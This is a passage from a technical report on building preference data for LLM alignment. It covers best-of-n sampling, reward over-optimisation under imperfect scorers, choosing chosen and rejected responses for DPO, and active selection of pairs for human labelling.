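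The formula is close to exact when n times the probability of the selected response is small, as it is for most long answers. Beirami and colleagues found it loose at about 20 samples for prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", where the model often gives the same response. They also proved that the best of n samples beats a fresh one at most n/(n + 1) of the time, and less often when there are ties. That limit is 83% for five candidates and 99.5% for 200.

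Best-of-n gains close to the most reward possible at its KL divergence. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that when rewards are normally distributed, no policy at a given KL divergence can raise the mean reward by more than σ√(2·KL). At n = 5 the limit is 1.27σ, and best-of-n gains 1.16σ, or 91% of it. At n = 200 it gains 94% of the limit. The KL-regularised policy from the derivation of DPO reaches the limit exactly, because multiplying a normal density by exp(reward/β) shifts its mean by σ²/β without changing its variance.

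### When the scorer is imperfect

These gains assume that the developer can recognise the best response, but in practice the developer relies on a scorer that makes mistakes. If scores and true rewards are jointly normal with correlation ρ, a response that scores z standard deviations above the average score has an expected true reward ρz standard deviations above the average reward. The highest-scoring of n responses has an average z of e_n, so its expected true gain is ρ·e_n·σ.

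With ρ = 0.6, the true gain is 0.70σ for five candidates and 1.65σ for 200. A perfect scorer would achieve a gain of 1.65σ with about 13 candidates. Raising the scorer's correlation from 0.6 to 0.8 improves the gain as much as increasing the number of candidates from five to 10, or from 200 to more than 4,000. So a developer who already generates hundreds of candidates should probably spend any additional money on improving the scorer.

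Reward models improve slowly as they are trained on more comparisons. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for human preferences. They trained three smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by the large one, then used each to pick the best of n responses to 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. For each training set, they recorded the highest gain at any n, as scored by the large model. This gain grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, √(log M) fitted only slightly better than log M (R² of 0.992 against 0.990), but far better than √M (0.803).

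Their theory gives a rough guide to choosing n. The KL divergence that a reward model can support grows with log M, where M is the number of comparisons it was trained on, and the divergence of best-of-n grows with log n. A reward model trained on more comparisons can therefore usefully rank more candidates. The theoretical bounds place the growth of the useful n between √M and M. The experiments used only a reward model's labels, so the result still needs to be tested with human labels.

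### How more samples can hurt

In the joint normal model, a weak scorer makes extra samples less useful but never harmful, because the model assumes the scorer's errors are equally large at every score. If the errors are larger among the highest-scoring responses, extra samples can lower the quality of the selected response.

Yano and colleagues analyse this for problems with right and wrong answers. Suppose the correct responses to a problem have scores with mean μc and standard deviation σc, and the wrong ones have mean μw and standard deviation σw. Both distributions are normal. The scorer is good on average, so μc is larger than μw, but wrong responses vary more, so σw is larger than σc. Best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring correct response beats the highest-scoring wrong one. For large n, these two maxima are roughly

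μc + σc√(2 log n) and μw + σw√(2 log n).

The approximation ignores the fact that only some of the n responses are correct. The correct maximum starts ahead because of its higher mean, but the wrong maximum grows faster. They meet when

√(2 log n) = (μc − μw) / (σw − σc).

Squaring both sides, halving and taking the exponential gives

n* = exp( (μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²) ).

With a mean gap of 1 and a spread gap of 0.4, n* is about 23. Halving the spread gap to 0.2 raises n* to about 270,000. Because n* is so sensitive to the spread gap, a developer would need very good estimates of the two spreads to use the formula for planning.

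The reversal happens, for example, when half of all responses are correct and scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.6 for correct responses, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for incorrect ones. A response that scores 2 is then correct with probability 0.75. The probability falls to 0.37 at a score of 3 and to 0.02 at a score of 4. Larger samples contain more of these extreme scores, and the response with the highest score is selected.

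In this example, exact calculation gives the following chances of selecting a correct response.

| n | Chance that the selected response is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 65% |
| 7 | 75% |
| 23 | 71% |
| 200 | 52% |

The peak comes at about n = 7, well before n*. Yano and colleagues say that n* marks roughly where the highest score among wrong responses catches up with the highest among correct ones, and is not the exact optimum, although it matched the best n well in their simulations. If correct responses have the wider spread instead, a large enough n always favours them.

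### Over-optimisation in measurements

Researchers had observed this pattern well before they had a theory of it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes experiments that used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgment and a smaller, trained reward model to select responses. According to Aouad and colleagues' summary, the gold reward first rose with the square root of the KL divergence and then fell. Both the rise and the fall took more KL divergence with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n.

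DPO shows a similar pattern, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the curve d(α − β log d) to the win rates of models trained with DPO and related methods, where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are fitted constants. The curve rises and then falls as d increases, and its typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence.

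Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, later explained how the best n depends on the scorer and the base distribution. Let ε be the scorer's root-mean-square error on responses from the base distribution. Let C measure how thinly the base distribution covers the responses of a good comparison policy, with larger values meaning thinner coverage. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they bound the shortfall from the comparison policy's reward by

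C/n + ε√n.

The first term falls as n grows because the samples are more likely to include a good response. The second rises because selection can make any response up to n times as likely, including ones the scorer badly overrates. The mean squared error on selected responses can therefore be as large as nε², which gives a root-mean-square error of up to ε√n. The sum of the two terms is smallest when n is proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3), so halving the scorer's error raises the best n by a factor of about 1.6.

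Huang and colleagues also prove that best-of-n loses about ε√n in some cases, so the second term is not just an artefact of the proof. They saw accuracy rise and then fall as n grew on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They propose limiting how much selection can favour the highest scores, and using extra samples to carry out that limited selection more accurately. This guarantees a minimum level of performance, however large n becomes.

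In larger tests, sampling more responses reduced accuracy on some problems but not overall. Yano and colleagues used 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a model, mostly from mathematics and programming. In about 71% of cases, the correct responses had a higher mean score and the wrong ones had a wider spread, a condition under which accuracy eventually declines as more responses are sampled. Yet accuracy over all problems was 2.8 to 6.0 percentage points higher at n = 8,192 than at n = 32 for the four reward models with tabulated results. Accuracy fell only among the problems where over-optimisation occurred, dropping from 15.8% to 3.7% for one reward model.

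The overall decline is rare even though the condition is common, partly because n* can be enormous. For GSM8K answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, putting the published average scores and variances into the formula gives an n* of about 18 for a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI, about 280 for a small Skywork model, and a 17-digit number for a larger Skywork model. These figures are rough because each average pools many problems, but they suggest that no single n is safe for every reward model.

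When the scorer overrates a response, the effect of including it in a preference dataset also depends on who labels it. If the highest-scoring response automatically becomes the chosen one, DPO trains the model to repeat the scorer's mistake. An independent labeller who compares it with another candidate can reject it, and the pair then trains the model to avoid the kind of response that the scorer overrates. A large n is therefore riskier when the scorer's ratings serve as the labels.

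### Should every prompt get the same n?

Extra samples help more on some prompts than on others, so giving every prompt the same n can't be quite optimal. Under the normal model, though, the loss is small. For example, if two prompts have rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 3 and share 20 samples, giving each prompt 10 yields a total expected gain of 6.16. The best split, 6 for the first and 14 for the second, yields 6.38, less than 4% more.

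The case for splitting samples unevenly across prompts is stronger when the developer needs at least one response above some standard. If half of the responses to a prompt meet the standard, five samples will almost always include one that does. If only 1% meet it, about 200 samples give an 87% chance of finding one. Beirami and colleagues analyse a method that adapts to this difference by sampling until a response reaches a set reward. If a share w of responses reach that reward, the method takes 1/w samples on average, and the response it returns has a higher reward than a fresh sample with probability 1 − w/2.

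When one response in 10 qualifies, this sequential method needs 10 samples on average and wins 95% of the time. Best-of-10 wins at most 91% of the time, and best-of-n needs 19 samples to reach 95%. But the sequential method moves further from the base distribution, with a KL divergence of 2.3 compared with about 2.0 for best-of-19. It would also need a limit on samples per prompt, since a few prompts that never yield a qualifying response could otherwise use up the whole budget.

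Yano and colleagues stop sampling early to avoid over-optimisation. After at least 32 samples for a prompt, their method fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores and assumes that the one with the higher mean contains the correct responses. It stops if the distribution with the lower mean is wider and the number of samples has passed the estimated n*. With a planned budget of 8,192 samples, the method used between 21% and 32% fewer samples and changed overall accuracy by less than one percentage point. Because it needs at least 32 samples, it doesn't apply to most published preference recipes, which generate fewer than 10 responses per prompt.

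Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, found no benefit from giving hard prompts more samples. They sampled 10 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt and called a prompt hard if a reward model gave its responses a low average score. For DPO, they then paired the best and worst of five responses. They measured success by length-controlled win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins against a baseline after correcting for judges' preference for long answers.

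Training an 8-billion-parameter Tülu model on the hardest quarter of the prompts gave a win rate of 24.2%, while equally large random sets of easier prompts averaged 29.5%. Choosing the best of 20 responses to hard prompts, instead of the best of five, did not raise the win rate. If the scores were normally distributed, it should have raised the chosen response from 1.16 to 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. But the two versions tried had win rates of 33.6% and 33.2%, compared with 34.4% for five samples on every prompt. Training on only the easiest 30% of prompts gave the highest win rate, 38.9%, compared with 33.5% for a random 30%.

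Xiao and colleagues conclude that the model was too weak to learn from the hard prompts, whatever the quality of the chosen responses. The more capable Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did almost equally well with hard prompts (34.3%) and easier ones (34.8%), which supports this conclusion. But some prompts with low average scores may not be hard, because comparing responses to the same prompt determines only the differences between their rewards, and this reward model may simply score those prompts low. Xiao and colleagues report that GPT-4o's difficulty ratings agreed with the average scores in more than 85% of the cases they checked, which makes this less of a concern.

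They also regard 10 samples as enough for a stable measure of difficulty, partly because a statistical test comparing 10 samples with 20 gave a p-value below 0.05, although a p-value that low is evidence that the two distributions differ. The average of 10 rewards has a standard error of about 0.32σ, so it is probably accurate enough for discarding the very worst prompts but too noisy for ranking similar ones. The developer can reuse the 10 responses as candidates for any prompt that is kept, so screening wastes only the samples drawn for the prompts it removes.

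## Choosing a pair when every candidate has been scored

Developers usually take the highest-scoring response to a prompt as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) applied this rule to five candidates per prompt, and later projects followed its example.

Suppose a model writes ten answers to a prompt, and their scores, in the order drawn, are 5.6, 2.8, 7.0, 4.6, 6.0, 1.0, 8.0, 5.1, 3.5 and 6.4. The mean μ is 5.0 and the standard deviation σ is 2.0. The table applies several rules to these scores.

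| Rule | Chosen | Rejected | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two draws, better one chosen | 5.6 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Highest and lowest of the first five | 7.0 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Highest and lowest of all ten | 8.0 | 1.0 | 7.0 |
| Highest, and another at random | 8.0 | 4.7 on average | 3.3 on average |
| Nearest to μ + 2σ and nearest to μ − 2σ | 8.0 | 1.0 | 7.0 |
| Nearest to μ + 2σ and nearest to μ + σ | 8.0 | 7.0 | 1.0 |
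| Highest of all ten, lowest of the first five | 8.0 | 2.8 | 5.2 |

With ten candidates, the response nearest to μ − 2σ is the lowest-scoring one. Even if a scoring glitch cut the lowest score from 1.0 to −3.0, σ would rise to 2.9 and that response would still be the nearest. Choosing the response nearest to μ − 2σ and choosing the lowest give different results only at larger n. About 2.3% of a normal distribution lies below μ − 2σ, so among 200 candidates the response nearest to that point is roughly the fifth lowest, while the lowest is on average 2.75σ below the mean.

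### More candidates, worse pairs

In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested the usual rule with many more than five candidates. They used four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: two base models that they first fine-tuned on conversations, and two instruction-tuned models from Meta and Mistral. Each model answered prompts from UltraFeedback at temperature 0.8, and the public reward model ArmoRM scored the answers. After one pass of DPO, the researchers measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model to compare answers to 805 questions with a baseline's.

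With few candidates, the usual rule worked well. These are the length-controlled win rates, in per cent.

| Starting model | Before DPO | n = 2 | n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 7.5 | 10.7 | 16.6 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1, fine-tuned | 6.9 | 15.1 | 16.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 23.8 | 31.9 | 45.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 17.6 | 22.0 | 31.0 |

The gains stopped beyond five candidates. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 46.9% with 20 candidates, then fell to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. The fine-tuned Llama base model fluctuated without improving, and Mistral-7B-Instruct rose slightly before declining. The models did not improve even though the chosen responses were getting better and the rejected ones worse, as the developer intended.

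To find out which response caused the problem, Xiao and colleagues sampled 200 responses per prompt and picked out seven by score: the minimum, the maximum, and those nearest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. These form 21 possible pairs, and the higher-scoring response in each was always the chosen one. They built a separate dataset for each of the 21 pairings and trained all four models on every dataset, which gave 84 trained models.

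The pair (μ + 2σ, μ − 2σ) did best in most cases. It gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a length-controlled win rate of 48.18%, about 3 points more than the usual rule gave with five candidates and about 5 more than it gave with 200. Pairs with small gaps did badly. For example, (μ + 2σ, μ + σ) reached only 34.63%. None of the 21 pairings left a model worse than it was before DPO.

A smaller set of runs with 400 candidates shows the pattern most clearly. The table gives the length-controlled win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

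| Rejected response | Chosen: maximum | Chosen: μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 42.0 | 39.4 |
| μ − 2σ | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| μ − σ | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| μ | 48.2 | 46.8 |
| μ + σ | 42.3 | 35.2 |
| μ + 2σ | 28.4 | – |

The table supports a looser conclusion than Xiao and colleagues' claim that μ − 2σ is the key to good results. When the maximum is the chosen response, rejecting an average response instead of the one at μ − 2σ lowers the win rate by less than one point. With 805 questions, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of up to about 1.8 points, so the differences among the three middle rows of that column may be noise. The drop at either end is much larger. A developer should avoid rejecting the very worst response out of hundreds, or one almost as good as the chosen response, but can choose from a wide range in between.

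Also with 200 candidates, rejecting the response nearest to μ − 3σ or μ − 4σ gave 44.1% and 43.6%, respectively, close to the 43.1% for rejecting the minimum. This is unsurprising, since the response nearest to either position is usually the minimum when 200 scores are roughly normal.

### The remedy and what its samples bought

Estimating σ takes many samples, so Xiao and colleagues propose a simpler procedure. The developer draws five responses and takes the lowest-scoring as the rejected one, then samples more until there are n in total and takes the highest-scoring of all n as the chosen one. A larger n improves the chosen response without changing the rejected one.

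They describe the worst of five responses as a stand-in for μ − 2σ. If scores are normally distributed, the worst of five averages only 1.16σ below the mean and falls below μ − 2σ just 11% of the time, so it is closer to μ − σ. Judging by the 400-candidate results, the difference hardly matters.

With this procedure, win rates generally rose as n increased from 5 to 200, with shrinking gains. The exception was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose win rate dropped slightly between 100 and 200. When a Skywork reward model replaced ArmoRM, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate rose with n and then levelled off.

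Whether the improvement justifies the sampling depends on the baseline. The next table shows the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. SimPO, the method in Meng and colleagues' paper, is a variant of DPO that doesn't use a reference model. Arena-Hard is another chat benchmark scored by a language model.

| Pairs and training method | n | Length-controlled win rate | Win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
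| Usual rule, DPO, figure quoted from *SimPO* | 5 | 48.2 | 47.5 | 35.2 |
| Usual rule, DPO, Xiao and colleagues' run | 5 | 45.2 | 47.9 | – |
| Usual rule, DPO, Xiao and colleagues' run | 400 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 34.5 |
| Proposed selection, DPO | 400 | 49.1 | 50.2 | 37.3 |
| Usual rule, SimPO, figure quoted from *SimPO* | 5 | 53.7 | 47.5 | 36.5 |
| Usual rule, SimPO, Xiao and colleagues' run | 400 | 44.6 | 43.9 | 34.8 |

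At 400 candidates, the proposed selection beats the usual rule by 7.1 points on the length-controlled win rate. The gain is smaller when compared with sampling only five candidates, which a developer could do instead. Against a five-candidate result that Xiao and colleagues quoted rather than ran themselves, it is 0.9 points on the length-controlled win rate, 2.7 on the plain win rate and 2.1 on Arena-Hard. Against their own five-candidate run, it is 3.9 points on the length-controlled win rate and 2.4 on the plain one. The two five-candidate DPO runs differ by 3 length-controlled points, as much as the benefit reported for the best of the 21 pairings.

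The row for the proposed selection probably doesn't test the worst-of-five procedure either, because its two AlpacaEval figures match those for pairing the highest-scoring response with the one at μ − 2σ.

Four hundred candidates take 80 times as much generation and scoring as five. At the earlier rates for an 8-billion-parameter model, UltraFeedback's roughly 61,000 prompts would cost about $30 with five candidates each and $2,300 with 400. This assumes 300-token prompts, 500-token answers and a reward model of the same size. Many developers can afford that, but the extra candidates improved results little outside chat benchmarks. On school mathematics problems, the Llama model scored 75.1% before DPO, 76.9% with five candidates and 77.3% with 200. On a set of science questions, it scored 61.4% with both five and 200.

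Other changes may help more. Meng and colleagues report that switching from an older scorer to ArmoRM markedly improved their results without adding candidates. In a later study of prompt difficulty, Xiao and colleagues went back to pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring of five responses.

### Why the very worst response makes a poor rejected one

Xiao and colleagues suspect that max–min pairs did not produce the best model because of overfitting. Across six datasets that all used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one, training loss fell further as the rejected response got worse, and so fell furthest for max–min pairs. They also argue on theoretical grounds that widely separated pairs give a weaker learning signal, because the gap between the highest and lowest of n normal scores with standard deviation σ grows roughly as 2σ√(2 log n), and log sigmoid(gap) flattens as the gap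 grows.

That argument puts the scorer's rewards into the DPO loss, where they don't belong. The gradient for a single pair is

−β · σ( h(y_l) − h(y_w) ) · [ ∇ log π(y_w) − ∇ log π(y_l) ], with h(y) = β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ).

Here h is the reward implied by the policy's own probabilities. The formula does not include the gap between the two responses' scores, so the pair scoring 8.0 and 1.0 in the earlier example starts with the same weight as the pair scoring 8.0 and 7.0.

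The scorer's gap can matter only indirectly, by affecting how quickly the policy learns to separate the two responses. When the implied gap h(y_w) − h(y_l) reaches 2, the weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.12 and the loss from 0.69 to 0.13. At a gap of 4, both are about 0.02. Very different responses are easy to separate, so max–min pairs probably reach these values sooner and then stop contributing much. Small changes to each token's log-probability are enough to separate them. The Llama-3-8B-Instruct runs used β = 0.01, so an implied gap of 2 means that log( π(y_w)/π(y_l) ) has risen by 200. For two 500-token responses, an average change of 0.2 per token in each would be enough.

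Low training loss is also weak evidence of overfitting here. Each model trained on its dataset only once, so the loss on a batch measured how well the policy separated pairs it had not yet trained on. A low loss suggests that the policy had learned features that reliably distinguish the best responses from the worst. The problem may be that those features do little to improve ordinary answers.

The first training step, when every pair has equal weight, shows how this could happen. With n = 200, practically every chosen response scores in the top 5% of the model's answers and practically every rejected one in the bottom 5%, so the middle 90% is almost absent from the data. With n = 5, about 77% of the chosen responses and 77% of the rejected ones come from that middle 90%. The proposed remedy keeps the extreme chosen response but takes the rejected one from ordinary poor answers, with a median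 at the 13th percentile.

The policy can also lower the loss by making the rejected response less likely, without making the chosen one more likely. If the rejected responses are peculiar enough to recognise easily, doing this may be the quickest way to reduce the loss, but it does little to improve the answers users will see. This could explain why an extreme chosen response did no comparable harm.

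Large samples make odd responses much more common in the data. Suppose that 1% of a model's answers are broken, for example by ending mid-sentence, and that the scorer ranks these below everything else. The lowest of five responses is then broken for 5% of prompts, and the lowest of 200 for 87%. A response can also come last because the scorer rated it too low, in which case DPO trains the model away from a good answer. A developer could check for both problems by reading a few dozen of the lowest-scoring responses.

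Longer answers probably don't explain the decline at large n. They are a possible cause because scorers often favour length, and max–min selection would exaggerate any such preference. DPO on the highest- and lowest-scored of five responses does lengthen answers. In the prompt-difficulty study by Xiao and colleagues, a Tülu model's average output nearly doubled in length after training on the easier prompts, and a Mistral model's grew by about a quarter. But judges also like long answers, so if length were the cause, the plain win rate should have held up better than the length-controlled one. Instead, it fell further between five and 400 candidates, from 47.9% to 42.0%, while the length-controlled rate fell from 45.2% to 42.0%.

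### Reward models benefit from the extremes

An older experiment found that taking the worst of many responses helped when training reward models. In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) first trained a preference model on half of a human-labelled dataset. For each prompt in the other half, they sampled 64 responses from a supervised model and used the preference model to pick the best and worst, which formed a new pair without human labelling. They then trained the final reward model on an equal mixture of human-labelled and new pairs.

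Their scorer compared two responses at a time, so they used a knockout tournament to find the best and worst of 64 responses. After a first round of 32 matches, winners played winners and losers played losers until one response remained in each group. This took 94 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair would have taken 2,016.

The table compares ways of making the extra pairs for summaries of Reddit posts. Accuracy is agreement with held-out human labels. The last column shows how often a separately trained judge preferred the reward model's top pick from 64 summaries to a single summary from the supervised model.

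| Training data for the reward model | Accuracy | Win rate of its best of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the human pairs | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Plus pairs of two random responses, labelled by the scorer | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Plus the best of 64 with a random response | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Plus the best and worst of 64 | 72.5% | 90.4% |

The gains grew with the number of candidates up to 64, the largest number tested. The new pairs raised accuracy by up to about 2.3%, while earlier work had found that doubling the human data added about 1%.

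One reason is that the scorer's labels are more reliable when the two responses' scores are far apart. Under the joint normal model used earlier, a scorer with a correlation of 0.6 orders two random responses correctly about 70% of the time, the highest- and lowest-scoring of five about 87% of the time, and the highest- and lowest-scoring of 64 about 99% of the time. Pace and colleagues prove a related result that doesn't require normal scores. If the scorer's preference probabilities are never off by more than ε, the label on the extreme pair is correct with probability at least 1 − 2ε as the number of candidates grows.

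Label accuracy matters in DPO too, but it doesn't require an extreme rejected response. With the same scorer, the best of 200 responses is actually better than the worst of five about 97% of the time, so the remedy keeps most of the benefit.

Examples of rare failures are also more useful to a reward model than to DPO. A reward model has to score whatever the policy writes, but with DPO, a policy that seldom produces a failure gains little from learning to avoid it. Even for reward models, the most unusual responses may not help. When Pace and colleagues removed the pairs that the supervised model was least likely to write, the reward model became better at picking the best of 64 responses.

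### Does the chosen response matter more than the gap?

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, varied the quality of the chosen and rejected responses separately. They gave each prompt five responses from various models and used a reward model to rank them as best, high, medium, low and worst. They then ran DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Tülu model, using 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts or 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2, a dataset of conversations written by volunteers. The model's length-controlled win rate was 12.7% before DPO. The table shows its win rates after DPO, each averaged over three runs.

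| Chosen | Rejected | UltraFeedback | Open Assistant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 15.2 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 17.0 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 17.4 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 20.9 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 19.2 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 19.3 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 19.6 |

On UltraFeedback, improving the chosen response from low to best added 10.7 points, while worsening the rejected one from high to worst added only 2.9. The rejected response's average score changed by 5.3 and the chosen response's by only 4.0, so the chosen response had about five times as much effect per unit of score. On Open Assistant 2, the ratio was about 3.5.

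Training on pairs whose chosen response was poor could also make the model worse. On a test of following precise instructions, the model scored 74.3 before training, 66.5 after training on low–worst pairs from Open Assistant 2, and 72.3 after training on best–worst pairs.

The usual rule gave the highest chat win rate on both datasets. This is consistent with Xiao and colleagues' results, because the worst response here is the worst of five, and the decline they reported appeared only with far more candidates.

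Pan and colleagues also tested the gap more directly by keeping the chosen responses identical and swapping the rejected ones. Widening the average gap from 1.92 to 3.54 raised the win rate by 1.4 points, and widening it from 1.34 to 4.51 raised it by 0.8 points. Improving the chosen responses while holding the gap roughly constant raised it by 7.1 to 8.7 points. Wide gaps therefore seem to help mainly because pairs selected for them tend to have better chosen responses.

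The choice of rejected response still matters. All of these gaps were at least 1.34 on average, and Xiao and colleagues found a steep loss when the rejected response was nearly as good as the chosen one. The responses in Pan and colleagues' experiment also came from several models, so a higher-quality chosen response could let the Tülu model imitate a stronger model. Candidates from a single policy differ less, and the gap mattered more in the delta-learning experiments, where both responses came from small models.

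Their theory explains part of the asymmetry. Suppose the chosen responses are fixed and the rejected ones are random draws from the current policy. The average of ∇ log π(y) over a policy's own responses is zero, so while all the weights are near one half, the rejected responses contribute nothing to the average update. The update is then ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, plus a small penalty for moving away from the reference model. In their experiments, DPO of this kind reached 37.6% on UltraFeedback and 19.0% on Open Assistant 2, compared with 35.8% and 18.7% for plain fine-tuning on the same chosen responses. The rejected responses no longer cancel out if the developer selects them by score, because they are then not random draws.

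Pan and colleagues also derive the policy that minimises the DPO loss when chosen and rejected responses come independently from distributions π_w and π_l:

π_DPO(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · ( π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x) )^(1/β).

So log(π_w/π_l) acts as the reward. The formula itself treats the chosen distribution π_w and the rejected distribution π_l symmetrically. Pan and colleagues argue that the chosen one matters more because, where chosen responses are already very rare, the ratio is close to zero whatever the rejected distribution looks like, so making the rejected responses worse changes little.

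Applied to max–min selection, the formula suggests another reason for the decline at large n. If a response beats a share u of the model's answers, best-of-n selection multiplies its probability by n·u^(n−1), and by symmetry worst-of-n selection multiplies it by n·(1 − u)^(n−1). The implied reward is therefore (n − 1) · log( u / (1 − u) ). Going from five candidates to 200 multiplies this reward by about 50, which has the same effect on the target policy as dividing β by 50. Xiao and colleagues list one value of β for each model, so a larger β might have reduced the decline. The calculation is only suggestive, because the highest and lowest of the same n responses aren't independent and a single pass of training stops well short of the minimum.

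A developer can also use the same formula to decide which responses to reject. For training to reach the ideal policy from the derivation of DPO, π_w/π_l must be proportional to exp(r). *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) works out the case where the chosen responses are ordinary draws from the reference model. In terms of reward, its condition makes π_l proportional to π_ref · exp(−r). If the reference model's rewards are normally distributed on the Bradley–Terry scale with standard deviation σ, the ideal rejected responses have a mean reward σ² below the reference model's. That is one standard deviation below if σ is 1, and two below if σ is 2.

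When the chosen response is the best of 200 and σ is 2, however, the same condition puts the ideal rejected response about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. This pairing is close to the one that gave the worst result in the 400-candidate runs, 28.4%. The formula assumes unlimited data and training to convergence, and it is a poor guide to a single pass over about 60,000 pairs.

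## Choosing which candidates to label

When people do the labelling, a developer can generate far more candidates than anyone will read, and must pick two to compare without knowing what a labeller would think of any of them. Active learning methods use the labels collected so far to work out which comparison would be most useful next, rather than simply pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses.

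### The information in one label

Suppose a reward model r has parameters θ, and a labeller who behaves as Bradley–Terry supposes picks response a over response b with probability p. Let y be 1 if the labeller picks a and 0 otherwise. The log-probability of the label is y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p). The slope of the sigmoid is p(1 − p), so differentiating with respect to θ gives

(y − p) · g, with g = ∇r(a) − ∇r(b).

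The vector g describes how differently the two rewards change when the parameters change. In a reward model that adds up weighted features of a response, g is simply the difference between the two responses' features. Since y has variance p(1 − p), the average square of this derivative, known as the Fisher information, is

information = p(1 − p) · g².

With more than one parameter, g² becomes the matrix g·gᵀ. Feng and colleagues prove a version of this for DPO, where r is the reward implied by the policy. For large datasets, the covariance of the fitted parameters is at most a constant times the inverse of the average information, divided by the number of labels. Pairs with more information therefore reduce the number of labels needed to estimate the reward to a given precision.

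The factor p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, when the two responses have equal rewards. It falls to 0.105 when the reward gap is 2 and to 0.018 when the gap is 4, where the labeller's choice is almost certain in advance. The factor g² is often larger for pairs with a wider reward gap, since responses with similar features tend to have similar rewards. Feng and colleagues advise looking for pairs that are close in reward but have very different gradients.

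The balance between the two factors depends on the reward model. In the simplest case, the reward is θ times a single feature, such as the number of correct facts in an answer. The feature difference is then the reward gap Δ divided by θ, and the information is p(1 − p)·Δ²/θ². The table gives illustrative values, omitting the constant θ².

| Reward gap | Chance that the better response wins | p(1 − p) | p(1 − p) × gap² |
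|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 0.42 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.076 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.002 | 0.09 |

Setting the derivative of the last column to zero gives Δ·tanh(Δ/2) = 2, so the peak is near a gap of 2.4. In this model, ties and lopsided pairs are both less useful than pairs near that gap. A tie is useless because labellers split evenly between two answers with the same number of correct facts, whatever θ is.

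Suppose instead that every response has its own reward, with no shared features. The vector g then has the same length for every pair, so only p(1 − p) matters and ties are the best pairs to label. Real reward models lie between these extremes, because they share features across responses but have many features. Two answers may have equal rewards because one is more accurate and the other is friendlier. A label on that pair helps us estimate how much labellers value accuracy compared with friendliness.

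### Estimating rewards and their uncertainty

The developer doesn't know the true gap before buying the label, so these methods need to estimate each candidate's reward and how wrong that estimate could be. A common approach is to train an ensemble of reward models and measure how much they disagree. *ActiveUltraFeedback* reduces the computation by using one frozen language model to turn a prompt and response into a list of numbers, then training 20 small networks, called heads, that each predict a reward from that list. The mean of these rewards is the estimate, and their standard deviation measures the uncertainty.

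The heads start from different random weights. During training, their rewards converge for the kinds of response that have many labels and continue to differ for the others. A penalty keeps each head near its own starting point early on, so that the heads don't converge too soon. Another penalty keeps rewards centred on zero. Without it, one head could score every response 100 points higher than another and fit the labels equally well, and the difference would look like uncertainty.

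In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) train a single reward model instead of an ensemble. They then measure how sharply the loss curves around the fitted values of the roughly 512 weights in its last layer. Where the loss is nearly flat, quite different weights would fit the labels almost as well, so any reward that depends on those weights is uncertain. This technique, the Laplace approximation, treats the plausible weights as normally distributed around the fitted ones.

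### Four selection rules on one prompt

Suppose four candidates have these made-up estimates. The range is one standard deviation either side of the mean.

| Candidate | Estimated reward | Standard deviation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.3 | 2.7 to 3.3 |
| B | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.0 to 3.2 |
| C | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 to 3.0 |
| D | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.8 to −0.2 |

Infomax selects the pair whose comparison has the least predictable outcome, regardless of whether the responses are good. For each pair, it calculates the highest and lowest win probabilities that the ranges allow. B's chance of beating C could be as high as σ(3.2 + 1.0) = 0.99 or as low as σ(2.0 − 3.0) = 0.27. The difference of 0.72 is the largest of any pair, so Infomax selects B and C. For A and D, the difference is only 0.04.

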